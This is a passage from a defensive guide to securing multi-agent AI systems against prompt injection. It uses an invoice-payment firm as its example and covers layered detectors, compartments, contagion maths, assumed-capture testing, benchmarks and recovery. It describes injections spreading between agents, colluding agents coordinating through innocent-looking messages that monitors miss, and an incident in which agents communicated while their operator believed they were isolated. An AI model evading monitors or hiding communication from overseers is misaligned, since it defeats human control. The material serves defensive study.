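The two detectors have the best average scores. If their failures are independent within each type of attack, together they miss 40.6% of attacks, because both miss nearly all forgeries. One detector and the purchase-order match together miss only 6.75%. The two checks with the best averages are therefore not always the best pair, and average scores alone are not enough to choose one. For this reason, Littlewood and Strigini recommend measuring intrusion detectors separately for each category of attack.

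These percentages all depend on the mix of attacks, which the attacker controls. An attacker who finds one email from the shared 2% can send only that email, and the three layers will then stop none of the attacks. The comparison with castle walls is most misleading here, because besiegers needed more ladders for a second wall, whereas a working injection can be copied with almost no effort.

### Whether different models share weaknesses

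Two agents that run on the same model are likely to share its weaknesses, much as two copies of a wall would share a design flaw. Littlewood and Strigini give the example of the internet's 13 root name servers, which computers consult to find addresses. Physically attacking all the buildings that house them would take nearly 13 times the effort of attacking one. Guessing a separate strong password for each server would multiply the effort in the same way. But a back door in software that all 13 used would let an attacker into every server for little extra work, even if distance protected them from fire, flood and soldiers.

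Using models from different developers should help, but published results give little indication of how much. The Gray Swan benchmark consists of attacks that worked across several models, so some injections clearly transfer. Within 15 attempts, these attacks succeeded in 2.0% of cases against Opus 5 and 20.0% against GPT-5.6 Sol. If a firm could use the two models as successive layers and their failures were unrelated, 0.4% of attacks would beat both. If every attack that beat Opus 5 also beat Sol, the figure would be 2.0%. The averages are consistent with either case. Developers could resolve this by publishing which attacks succeeded against each model.

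A second model offers less protection against forged records. Once the telltale flaws were removed, both models accepted all or nearly all of Wang and Mannby's forged corrections, so using one model to check the other would have helped very little. Yang and colleagues note that shared prompts and shared evidence can make agents behave alike, as a shared model can. If two models read the same convincing forgery, it is a common cause of failure, however good the models are. A useful second layer checks different evidence, such as the purchase order.

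### The ship's bulkheads

A bulkhead is a watertight wall between two compartments of a ship. If the hull is breached, one compartment floods and the ship stays afloat, because the wall keeps water out of the next compartment regardless of what the crew does or believes.

This property has a counterpart in software. Access rules and separate execution environments stay in force no matter what text a compromised model writes, so the bulkhead is a better guide than the castle to designing a system of agents. Axelrod describes the 2011 attack on DigiNotar, a company that issued the certificates browsers use to recognise genuine websites. An Iranian hacker used the company to issue over 500 false certificates for domains including Google's, which exposed some 600,000 requests to interception. An audit found, among other failings, that DigiNotar had segmented its network poorly, so a breach in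 one part would spread to others.

The comparison with a ship's compartments is limited because agents can hold the same information. A ship with ten holds loses a tenth of its cargo when one floods, but ten agents may each hold a copy of the same secret. If each agent independently has a 2% chance of being captured, the chance that at least one leaks the secret is 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18%. Axelrod contrasts two analogies. The biodiversity analogy suggests that varied systems will survive an attack that kills some of them, while the weakest-link analogy suggests that varied systems holding the same information are only as safe as the least secure one. The first applies to keeping a service running, which extra agents can help with, and the second applies to private data, which should be in as few compartments as possible.

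A ship's crew can shut the doors in its bulkheads during an emergency, because little has to pass through them until the danger is over. The invoice system has to pass something between compartments for every invoice, so its safety depends on how tightly it restricts what can pass. The program that moves values between the agents also touches every compartment, so a flaw in it would expose all of them. The firm should keep that program short enough for someone to read in full, and should let no agent edit it.

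### Air gaps and one-way valves

An air gap separates a computer from every network. A one-way valve, also called a data diode, lets data travel in one direction only. Both work because a physical path is missing, and no message can create one.

A designer using a one-way valve must first decide which way data may flow. Protecting a secret requires blocking data from leaving, whereas protecting a decision from manipulation requires blocking data from entering. A valve that let supplier emails in and nothing out would stop a captured agent from leaking records, but it would still let in an email containing a false account number.

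The outward valve is useful where nothing needs to return. Each of the firm's agents can send its activity to a log store that it can't read or alter, so hostile text in one agent's log entry can't reach another agent through the store. The Payment Agent can't have such complete protection, because it has to be told which invoice to pay. Most privileged agents also need to receive some content, so the designer still has to decide what a narrow channel may carry.

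People also tend to move data across air gaps. Betz and Stevens argue that a sensible account of cyberspace includes its users as well as its machines, so an air gap belongs on the diagram as a link that people use occasionally. Containment can also fail by letting something out. Goldman and Arquilla recall that Stuxnet, a worm aimed at an Iranian nuclear facility, was supposed to stay at the site until it deleted itself, but it escaped.

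### Quarantine and contagion

Computer scientists have compared hostile programs to germs since at least 1980. Betz and Stevens recount that Kraus explored the link between self-reproducing programs and biological viruses that year. He cautioned that the comparison is limited, because a biological virus forces its way into a cell, whereas a program does nothing until the operating system runs it. Hostile text likewise has no effect on an agent until the agent reads it, but reading makes up most of an agent's work.

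A disease tends to spread when each carrier infects more than one other person on average. That average is the number of contacts multiplied by the chance of infection at each. If each captured agent passes hostile text to five others, and each recipient has a 0.3 probability of being captured, a captured agent infects 1.5 others on average and the outbreak tends to grow. With three contacts, the average is 0.9 and the outbreak tends to die out.

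| | Five contacts | Three contacts |
|---|---|---|
| Average infections per captured agent | 1.5 | 0.9 |
| New infections expected in the fifth round | 7.6 | 0.6 |
| Expected total, including the first agent | No limit | 10 |

The threshold at 1 matters to someone running thousands of agents. Being below it would give the invoice firm little reassurance, because the firm has only five agents and an outbreak can reach ten infections before dying out. The calculation also assumes that every contact is with an uninfected agent, which soon stops being true in a small group.

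A more serious problem with the 0.3 is that agents running the same model with similar instructions may all be infected by a given text or all resist it. People differ more, so a germ infects some and spares others. In the extreme case, an average of 0.3 means that 30% of hostile texts work on every agent and the rest work on none. A text that works then infects every contact, so cutting the contacts from five to three no longer prevents an outbreak. Unlike a germ, an attacker can also deliberately keep trying texts until one works.

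Herd immunity has the same problem as an analogy. Axelrod lists it among those worth considering. If enough of a population is immune, a disease can't reach the rest. If each infected agent infects 1.5 others on average, making more than a third of the agents immune would bring that average below 1. But those agents would have to be immune to whatever the attacker writes next, and the calculation assumes a mix of immune and vulnerable agents, which a single shared model can't provide.

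Jing and colleagues credit Lee and Tiwari's *Prompt Infection* (2024) with showing that one compromised agent can pass malicious instructions to others through ordinary messages. In 2025, researchers showed that an attack called CORBA could copy itself through a network of agents and block their useful work. The 2024 models are long out of date, but Laws and colleagues later found that a single malicious agent could make every task fail in some systems built on current models. That result doesn't require malicious instructions to spread, since one agent in the right place can do the damage directly.

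Quarantine works in medicine because illness develops over days and doctors can often recognise it before the patient has met many people. Agents exchange messages in seconds, and a compromised agent may appear to work normally. By the time a detector flags it, the hostile text may also have spread to a shared file, and isolating the agent won't remove it from there.

The advice to isolate by default, before anyone suspects an infection, still applies. Unlike a doctor, the designer of a multi-agent system chooses how many contacts each agent has. In the redrawn invoice system, the Mail Reader sends free text to no other agent, so the average number of agents it infects is zero, whatever the probability of capture. It can still pass on false values, but those values don't reproduce.

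### The guard at the gate

Unlike a wall, a guard can judge whether a visitor's story makes sense, remember someone he turned away an hour ago, and arrest anyone who tries to force their way in. The possibility of arrest makes each attempt risky for the visitor.

A language model in the same role has the judgement of a human guard without the other advantages. It reads the attacker's words in the same context window as its own instructions. An intruder can deceive or bribe a human guard too, but a trick that works on one guard may not work on the next, whereas one that works on a model is likely to work wherever that model is used as a guard. If each message goes to a fresh context, the model also has no memory of earlier attempts. An intruder who is caught can be arrested, but an attacker whose email fails can usually send another. The attackers in Nasr and colleagues' study exploited this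 freedom to retry.

Some messages would also get past careful inspection. Yang and colleagues describe two compromised agents that coordinate through a message with a hidden meaning. The message follows the protocol, and a monitor that reads it detects nothing wrong. Similarly, a guard who searches every bag would let through an innocent-looking letter that only the recipient can interpret.

A turnstile is a better model for a gate because it checks only for a valid ticket. The invoice firm's gates check for a purchase order in the same way, so no argument in an email can change the result. A turnstile can still be passed with a stolen or forged ticket, so the security of the gates depends on who can create a purchase order.

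The guard still has a place behind the turnstile, as a judging agent that can only refuse what the code has already allowed.

### What software defenders can do that a garrison can't

Physical comparisons can make a defender's position look worse than it is, because they imply that the terrain is fixed. Betz and Stevens observe that cyberspace, unlike the sea or the air, is man-made and changeable. Its owners can switch off the hardware, or alter the software to forbid something it used to allow.

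The invoice firm uses this freedom when it starts a new Mail Reader for every email, which a castle could match only by building a new gatehouse and posting a new guard for each visitor. Anything the email did to the agent disappears with the agent. The firm can also attack an exact copy of the whole system without risking any money, and it can record every message and tool request in full, whereas the survivors of a siege have only their memories to work from.

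These advantages have limits. Jing and colleagues warn that an attack is much harder to undo when it involves shared memory and a network of agents. A reset also doesn't recover money sent to a criminal's bank account. And a firm can reset only its own agents, since what Reid and colleagues call its unilateral reach ends at the edge of the firm. If a supplier's agent is sending hostile messages, the firm can only stop accepting them and telephone the supplier.

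### Whether the analogies are worth using

Goldman and Arquilla defend analogies on practical grounds. They wanted to help busy senior people understand a fast-moving subject, and people understand new things by connecting them to familiar ones. A finance director who has never heard of a context window can see why a ship has compartments, and may then pay for similar separation in an AI system. Bishop and Nance (2011), in *The Strengths and Challenges of Analogical Approaches to Computer Security Education*, consider analogies particularly effective for teaching computer security, though they acknowledge challenges.

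Betz and Stevens worry more about how analogies affect the people who use them. They think military language encourages groupthink and leaves less room for solving problems together, and that biological language can hide the fact that someone wrote a computer virus on purpose. They also cite a dispute among computer scientists over the word "virus", which one security expert considers accurate and another group calls seriously misleading. Even that group concedes that medical terms can suggest ideas worth trying.

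An analogy can also mislead because people misunderstand the event it refers to. In the same volume as Goldman and Arquilla's introduction, James Wirtz examines the fear of a "cyber Pearl Harbor", a devastating attack that comes without warning. The attack on Pearl Harbor followed a long breakdown in relations between the United States and Japan, and the US Navy had already considered a carrier strike on Hawaii in its war games. A Carnegie Endowment (2017) volume sensibly argues that different analogies both inform and misinform thinking about cyber conflict.

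The critics are right about one expensive mistake in designing agent systems. A firm that thinks of security as a stack of walls will keep buying detectors, even though the fourth one in the example above reduced successful attacks only from 2.05% to 2.00%. But the firm could have found this error by extending the analogy and asking whether one ladder fits all four walls, meaning whether the same attack can evade all four detectors. Analogies are good at raising such questions, but the answers depend on the system's own miss rates, the overlap between them and the number of contacts.

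### Common causes in the invoice system

The invoice firm can apply that question to its own safeguards by writing down what each one relies on.

| Safeguard | What it relies on | What would fail with it |
|---|---|---|
| The Mail Reader resists injection | Its model | The email detector, if it runs on the same model |
| The program matches the invoice to an order | The purchase-order database | The payment tool's check that the order is open, and the amount it pays |
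| The program checks that staff have confirmed the bank account | A field in the supplier database | The payment tool's check of the same field |
| The Web Checker looks up the supplier | The official company register | None of the others, but it can't detect someone posing as an active supplier |

The checks in the second and third rows are not fully independent layers of defence. The payment tool repeats the program's checks in case something changes between approval and payment, and it does this well. But both components read the same records, so anyone who can alter those records can defeat both checks.

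The third row also shows a mistake in the earlier design. The Ledger Agent may change any field in a supplier's record except the bank details, including the field that records whether staff have confirmed the account. A captured Ledger Agent could therefore mark an unconfirmed account as confirmed. It couldn't enter a criminal's account number, but it could bypass staff confirmation for one that had got into the records some other way.

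The firm makes three changes. First, it moves the confirmations into a separate store that holds the exact account number each supplier confirmed. Only the clerks' approval tool can write to this store, and the payment tool checks the account against it before paying. Second, the firm runs the email detector on a model from a different developer than the Mail Reader's, and chooses the pair by counting the test attacks that beat both. Third, staff who create purchase orders are not allowed to confirm bank accounts, so deceiving one person can't produce both a false order and a false account to pay it into.

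## Testing the design, keeping it sound and recovering from a breach

The invoice firm's design depends on the claim that a captured Mail Reader or Web Checker can do little harm. The firm can test this claim by assuming that an injection has already worked, instead of waiting for one that does.

### The assumed-capture test

The tester works on a copy of the system connected to a dummy bank, and replaces an exposed agent with a script that sends the worst output an attacker could produce through that agent's channels. The rest of the system runs as usual. The tester then counts the unsafe actions that occur outside the replaced agent.

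A script works better than a real model for these tests. *Parallax* (2026) presents software that checks an agent's proposed actions before they run. In its preliminary tests, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Llama 3.1 8B refused every harmful request. No attack succeeded even with the checks off, so the tests did not measure whether the checks worked. A later test bypassed the model and submitted 280 harmful actions directly. All 280 ran with the checks off, and three ran with the default checks on.

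For the invoice firm, the test has four steps:

1. List the unsafe actions in advance. They include paying an unconfirmed account, paying without a matching order, paying twice, sending a supplier's record out of the firm, and storing text that another agent will read.
2. Replace the Mail Reader with a script that sends every failure code, the extreme values of every field, and false reports that match open orders.
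3. Count the unsafe actions in the records of the dummy bank, the databases and the firewall.
4. Repeat the test for the Web Checker, for both agents together (because one outsider can influence both), and then for each of the other agents.

The third step matters because a correct result can hide an unsafe action. In *SINGED* (2026), an agent chooses between pieces of code that produce identical outputs, although some also do something forbidden. Checking the output can't tell them apart, so the evaluation separately records what happens in the sandbox.

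The last step matters because the harm depends on the captured agents' position in the system, and their number is a poor guide to it. *Train Locally, Learn Together* (2026) measured how often systems complied with harmful requests. In a hierarchy, capturing the agent that combined the others' work raised the rate from 19.50% to 52.83%, while capturing a single analyst raised it less. In a chain, capturing the three downstream agents gave a rate of 40.88%, about the same as the 42.77% from capturing the Solver alone.

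The invoice firm's test finds a flaw. The script reports an invoice for goods that haven't arrived. The supplier and amount match an open order and the bank account is confirmed, so the program pays. A dishonest supplier could exploit this by sending the invoice early, without any injection. The firm adds a condition that warehouse staff must have recorded the delivery.

### Checking that the test means something

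A test may produce no unsafe actions only because the attack was faulty. To check, the tester runs the same script with the boundary removed. For the invoice firm, this means running it on the original system, where the false bank account should lead to a payment to the attacker. If it doesn't, the tester needs to fix the test before relying on a pass.

In *ORBIT*, a framework for testing multi-agent systems, Hagag, Anderson and colleagues (2026) describe a case where this control mattered. They had agents collude while assigning software tasks, but the agents gained no measurable advantage even without a defence. A defence tested only on that task would have appeared to work even if it did nothing.

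A system that refuses everything would also pass, so the tester runs legitimate tasks and counts how many the system wrongly blocks. *Parallax* reports both counts.

| Checks | Harmful actions that ran, out of 280 | Legitimate actions blocked, out of 50 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 280 | – |
| Default | 3 | 0 |
| Strictest | 0 | 18 |

Fourteen of the 18 wrongful blocks came from a classifier that was trained to recognise injected text and misclassified ordinary actions such as sending an email. The low attack figures are also optimistic, because they come from rules that were repaired after testing revealed gaps. A firm should set some attacks aside and use them only after it has finished making repairs.

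Counting blocked actions isn't enough to measure how much a defence hinders useful work. In a test by Hagag and colleagues, several agents worked on separate faults in the same software project. A monitor wrongly blocked at least one action in 28% of ordinary tasks, but the agents tried again and completed about as many tasks as they did without it. With the dual LLM pattern, the share of faults fixed fell by 9.2 percentage points because the pattern's summaries of tool outputs lost useful detail.

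The same experiment shows why the tester should capture agents in pairs as well as singly.

| Defence | Attacks that succeeded with one captured agent | Attacks that succeeded with two colluding agents |
|---|---|---|
| None | 72% | 30% |
| Warning in the agents' instructions | 64% | 40% |
| Monitor that judges each action alone | 12% | 30% |
| Guardian agent that remembers earlier actions | 12% | 34% |
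| Dual LLM | 48% | 24% |

The monitor and the guardian greatly reduced attacks by one agent, but no defence had a measurable effect on the colluding pair. Each colluding agent's actions could look harmless on their own. The two columns cover different attacks, so they don't show that a pair is less dangerous than one agent.

Hagag and colleagues used fixed attacks, and they acknowledge that this probably made the defences look better than they are. Nasr and colleagues showed how misleading such tests can be. The invoice firm's tester should therefore be able to read the gates' code, see which orders are open, and try again after each failure. A real attacker will usually know less, but the firm can't be sure how much less.

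### What current benchmarks measure

The invoice firm can take tasks and attacks from published benchmarks, but it can use few of them to answer its question. Yang and colleagues audited 44 evaluations of multi-agent security. Twenty-one studied a failure that a single agent could also have, but only six of those included a single agent for comparison. Readers can't tell from the other 15 whether using several agents made the failure worse.

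Thirteen of the 44 calculated an attack success rate, but they didn't all count the same thing. Suppose a system exchanges 20 messages in each of ten runs, and an attacker corrupts one message in each of six runs. The success rate is 60% per run and 3% per message. A designer needs to know what each rate counts before comparing two of them.

Hagag and colleagues give each agent a score, *C*ᵢ, of 0 if it refused the attack, 0.5 if it planned a harmful step and 1 if it carried one out. An attack succeeds if any agent scores 1. They also calculate the propagation depth, which is the average score of all *n* agents:

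Propagation depth = (*C*₁ + *C*₂ + … + *C*ₙ) / *n*

If only the captured agent in a group of five does something harmful, the attack counts as a success and the propagation depth is 0.2, but the assumed-capture test would record no unsafe actions because no other agent did anything harmful. *HARP* (2026) argues that existing benchmarks mainly measure attack success or final harm, and proposes a method for tracing how harm spreads from the parts under attack to the rest of the system.

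A full trace may show a hostile email and a later payment without showing whether the email caused the payment. An explicit graph of which events depended on which can help establish this, but only one of the 20 evaluations that recorded full traces in Yang and colleagues' audit produced such a graph.

The audit also found that 42 of the 44 evaluations kept the same agents throughout. The other two let the system create a few more, under a single administrator. These results are therefore weak evidence about marketplaces, where unfamiliar agents join and leave. This gap matters less to the invoice firm because its roles are fixed.

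Peters-Gill and colleagues have released MultiAgentDojo, their multi-agent version of AgentDojo, with the code for the CaMeL and multi-CaMeL tests. A designer could adapt its tasks, but its attacks succeed only if they fool a real model, so a strong model such as GPT-5.5 can resist them even when the agents are poorly arranged, and the test then misses the weakness.

### What zero failures can prove

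If 180 independent test runs produce no unsafe action, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 1.7%, at 95% confidence. With a true failure rate of *p*, the chance of 180 runs without a failure is (1 − *p*)¹⁸⁰, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 1.7%.

When a large number of trials *n* produces no failures, the 95% upper confidence limit on the failure rate *p* is approximately 3/*n*, which statisticians call the rule of three. The 3 comes from solving (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ −ln(0.05)/*n* ≈ 2.996/*n*.

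| Independent trials with no failures | Highest failure rate consistent with the result |
|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% |
| 60 | 4.9% |
| 180 | 1.7% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

The limit is easy to overlook when a table reports 0%. In one of Hagag and colleagues' tests, three defences stopped all 160 requests for harmful code, but the 95% interval for the failure rate still extended to 2.3%. That is higher than the 1.9% given by the rule of three because they used a slightly more cautious formula.

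Repeated runs of the same task may not be independent. Safin and colleagues ran 60 tasks three times each, producing 180 results. If each task nearly always gives the same result, the repeats add little information and the limit is closer to 4.9%. The rule also applies only to attacks like those in the test, so an attacker who finds a different kind can succeed every time.

The invoice firm doesn't need to sample where a gate is ordinary code, because running the same input through it 180 times proves no more than running it once. The tester can instead take each open order and report the exact amount, one penny more and one penny less, then repeat all three reports with the wrong supplier. The firm needs statistics for the parts that still depend on a model or a person.

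### How a sound design decays

A system can pass all these tests and later become unsafe. In one scenario from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies, a firm gives a procurement agent broad access and reviews its permissions only at the start. Over time, other agents come to rely on its output. An attacker then compromises a minor tool that the agent uses, and can change contracts and approve payments with the agent's authority. The logs look normal because the actions come from a trusted agent.

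Each change along the way might seem reasonable. The table lists likely ones for the invoice firm.

| Change | Sign | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| A developer gives an exposed agent a new tool | The agent's tools differ from the approved list | Disable the tool until the firm has repeated the trace and the assumed-capture test |
| Two agents start sharing a memory to save time | Both have access to the same store | Separate the store, or treat both agents as exposed |
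| A developer opens a channel for debugging and forgets it | An agent can read logs, or free text appears where the design allows only codes | Close the channel, and give future ones an expiry date |
| Staff approve requests without reading them | Approvals take seconds, or false requests planted as a test get through | Send fewer requests and show the original evidence |
| The program reuses an earlier permission check | A suspended supplier or a retired agent still gets access | Check permission at every use |

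The debugging channel is easy to miss because people don't think of it as part of the product. A developer investigating misread invoices might copy whole emails into a log and let the Planner search it. Strangers' text can then reach the Planner without passing through a gate.

The firm should repeat the exposure trace for every change, including those to an agent's instructions. It can store the system diagram as a file beside the software's settings, so that a program can repeat the trace automatically and block any change that exposes another agent. Yang and colleagues warn that a defence's trust assumptions can also become false while a system is running, if agents join, messages take new routes or authority passes to another agent. If a system changes in these ways, the trace needs to run continuously.

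The trace covers only the links someone has recorded. In a 2026 incident, agents had been communicating with one another while their operator believed they were isolated, so a firm has to test isolation instead of assuming it. The invoice firm can put a random string in a test email and search the other agents' inputs and files for it. If the string appears in any of them, the diagram is missing a link.

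People who receive many approval requests tend to approve them without reading them. This approval fatigue is harder to detect because the records look complete. Nguyen and colleagues note that a compromised agent can present a harmful action so confidently that a person approves it. *Parallax* limits how many approval requests people receive and, by default, refuses any request that nobody answers within five minutes. A refusal is safe for a payment that can wait, but an attacker could still delay genuine work by filling the queue.

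The firm can measure how often clerks approve false requests by occasionally planting one that asks them to confirm a bank account. Even if clerks reject all of the first 20, they might still approve up to 13.9% of such requests, according to the table for the rule of three. The planted requests have to resemble real frauds, and the payment tool must be unable to act on them.

### Why removing the hostile email is not enough

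Yang and colleagues distinguish containment, which stops hostile influence from spreading further, from recovery, which repairs what it has already changed. Deleting the malicious email contains the attack but leaves in place any record, permission or payment that resulted from it.

Recovery has five steps, in this order:

1. **Stop** the affected agents and any actions that are waiting to run, so that the damage doesn't grow during the investigation. Save a copy of the logs.
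2. **Revoke** the agents' credentials and unused approvals, because an attacker may have copied them.
3. **Find** everything derived from the hostile input, including summaries, plans, stored records and actions.
4. **Purge or restore** what the search finds. Delete false material, and recover damaged records from copies made before the attack.
5. **Replay** the logged inputs through the repaired system, without letting it act on the outside world, and compare the results with what happened.

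Responders have to search for anything derived from a false memory before they delete the original record, because deleting it can destroy the evidence of what came from it. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) describes research on summaries, plans and saved working state that can survive after someone deletes the record they came from. Telling an agent to ignore a false memory doesn't remove it, and *From Storage to Steering* (2026) describes how the agent can return to its earlier behaviour when it next retrieves the memory.

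*Replicating Belief, Not Bits* (2026) points out that the false information may also remain in an agent's context window after a database is restored. The simplest remedy is to shut down every agent that read it and start new ones with empty contexts.

*memorywire* (2026), which proposes a standard format for agents' memories, compares several ways of cleaning a memory store. The test adds 30 hostile entries and scores each method by this formula:

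Recovery score = harmonic mean of (share of hostile entries removed, share of useful memory kept) × resistance to the hostile content returning

The harmonic mean is low if either share is low, so doing nothing and wiping the store both score zero. A hypothetical method that removes 90% of the hostile entries, keeps 60% of the useful memory and has a resistance of 0.9 scores 0.72 × 0.9, or about 0.65.

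The best of the seven methods, with a score of 0.64, deleted every entry that came from an untrusted source. Detectors that searched for suspicious content scored 0.036, because the hostile entries were plausible false facts. The winning method uses a field that *memorywire* promotes, so an independent test would be valuable. But the result makes sense, because a false bank account looks like any other and can be identified only by its origin.

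Deleting by source can also remove useful work. *From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions* (2026) presents a method that instead links each memory to the actions that depended on it. The method disables memories that have no independent support and replays only the affected steps needed for the answer. In 150 controlled cases, it recovered the correct answer immediately in 85.3%, compared with 77.3% when a language model chose the repairs. It kept every harmless memory, but errors recurred in 26.6%, more often than when the model chose the repairs. The tests began with the faulty memories already identified, and finding them may be the hardest part of a real recovery.

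There is little other evidence about how well recovery works. *Always-On Agents* (2026) found that only 27 of 435 works on persistent agents offered any way to roll back changes, and that none reported how often recovery succeeded or what resources it took. It also found no research on rollback across several agents. A firm therefore has to rehearse recovery on its own system.

### Recovering from a captured Mail Reader

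Suppose a clerk discovers on Thursday that an email from Monday captured a Mail Reader. That Mail Reader shut down on Monday, but its report remains in the log.

1. **Stop.** The program pauses payments and starts no new Mail Readers. New emails wait in the mailbox while the firm copies the logs.
2. **Revoke.** The firm cancels the Mail Readers' access keys and every unused payment approval issued since Monday. It also replaces the key that signs approvals if there is any sign that someone else had it.
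3. **Find.** Staff search the log for Monday's email and follow each value that came from it. The captured Mail Reader had reported a due date three weeks too early, and the program paid £4,800 because of it. Staff then look for similar emails, since the attacker may have sent several.
4. **Purge or restore.** The firm deletes the false report and corrects the due date. The payment went to the supplier's confirmed account for goods that had arrived, so the firm has lost three weeks' use of the money. Software can't undo that, so a clerk has to decide whether to contact the supplier.
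5. **Replay.** The firm runs every email since Monday through new Mail Readers in the test copy and compares the payments with the real ones. A clerk examines each difference, because models can also give different answers without an attack.

The search works only if the log links each report, approval and payment to the email it came from. The firm has to record those links from the start, since nobody can reliably reconstruct them after a breach.

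In the original system, with its shared notes file, every record change and payment since Monday would be suspect, including those for other suppliers. Separation therefore shortens recovery as well as limiting the attack.

### What official guidance asks for

The Australian Signals Directorate published *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* in May 2026 with agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The agencies recommend many of the same measures, including separating agents by function, controlling what passes between them, keeping risky agents in their own domains, and stopping agents from writing to logs. They also recommend having ways to return to a known good state, and tested procedures to detect, contain and recover from a compromised agent.

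The designer or operator, not the agent, should decide which actions need human approval. For high-stakes actions, the agencies recommend requiring agreement between several agents as well as a person's approval. Agreement adds little protection if the agents all rely on the same email.

The agencies' most restrictive advice is to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. Paying suppliers doesn't obviously qualify, however well the firm separates its agents. The agencies also advise considering alternatives to agents for repetitive work. The firm's Payment Agent now only passes an invoice reference and an approval to a tool, which ordinary code could do. Replacing the agent with code would bring the design closer to the advice and leave one fewer agent to test.

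The US still lacks more detailed guidance for multi-agent systems. NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* is a project to adapt the institute's general catalogue of security controls to particular kinds of AI system. An executive order of September 2026 told US agencies to use "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence", and NIST renamed the project on 20 October. At that point, NIST had published a concept paper and an annotated outline for predictive AI, but no controls for multi-agent systems, which it listed only as a proposed use case.

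NIST, NSA and CISA published ten voluntary practices for responding to AI incidents on 16 October. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* reports that they include confirming that an incident is contained before agents resume work. The practices mainly address agents that exceed their instructions during training or evaluation. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* explains that the agencies' definition of a "control incident" excludes actions caused by prompt injection, because an attacker instructed the agent to take them. A captured Mail Reader would therefore fall outside the definition, though the firm could still use the practices.

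The invoice firm's case fits better under ordinary cybersecurity incidents. According to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*, NIST plans to update its main incident-response guide to cover attacks on AI systems and to develop related guidance on autonomous agents.
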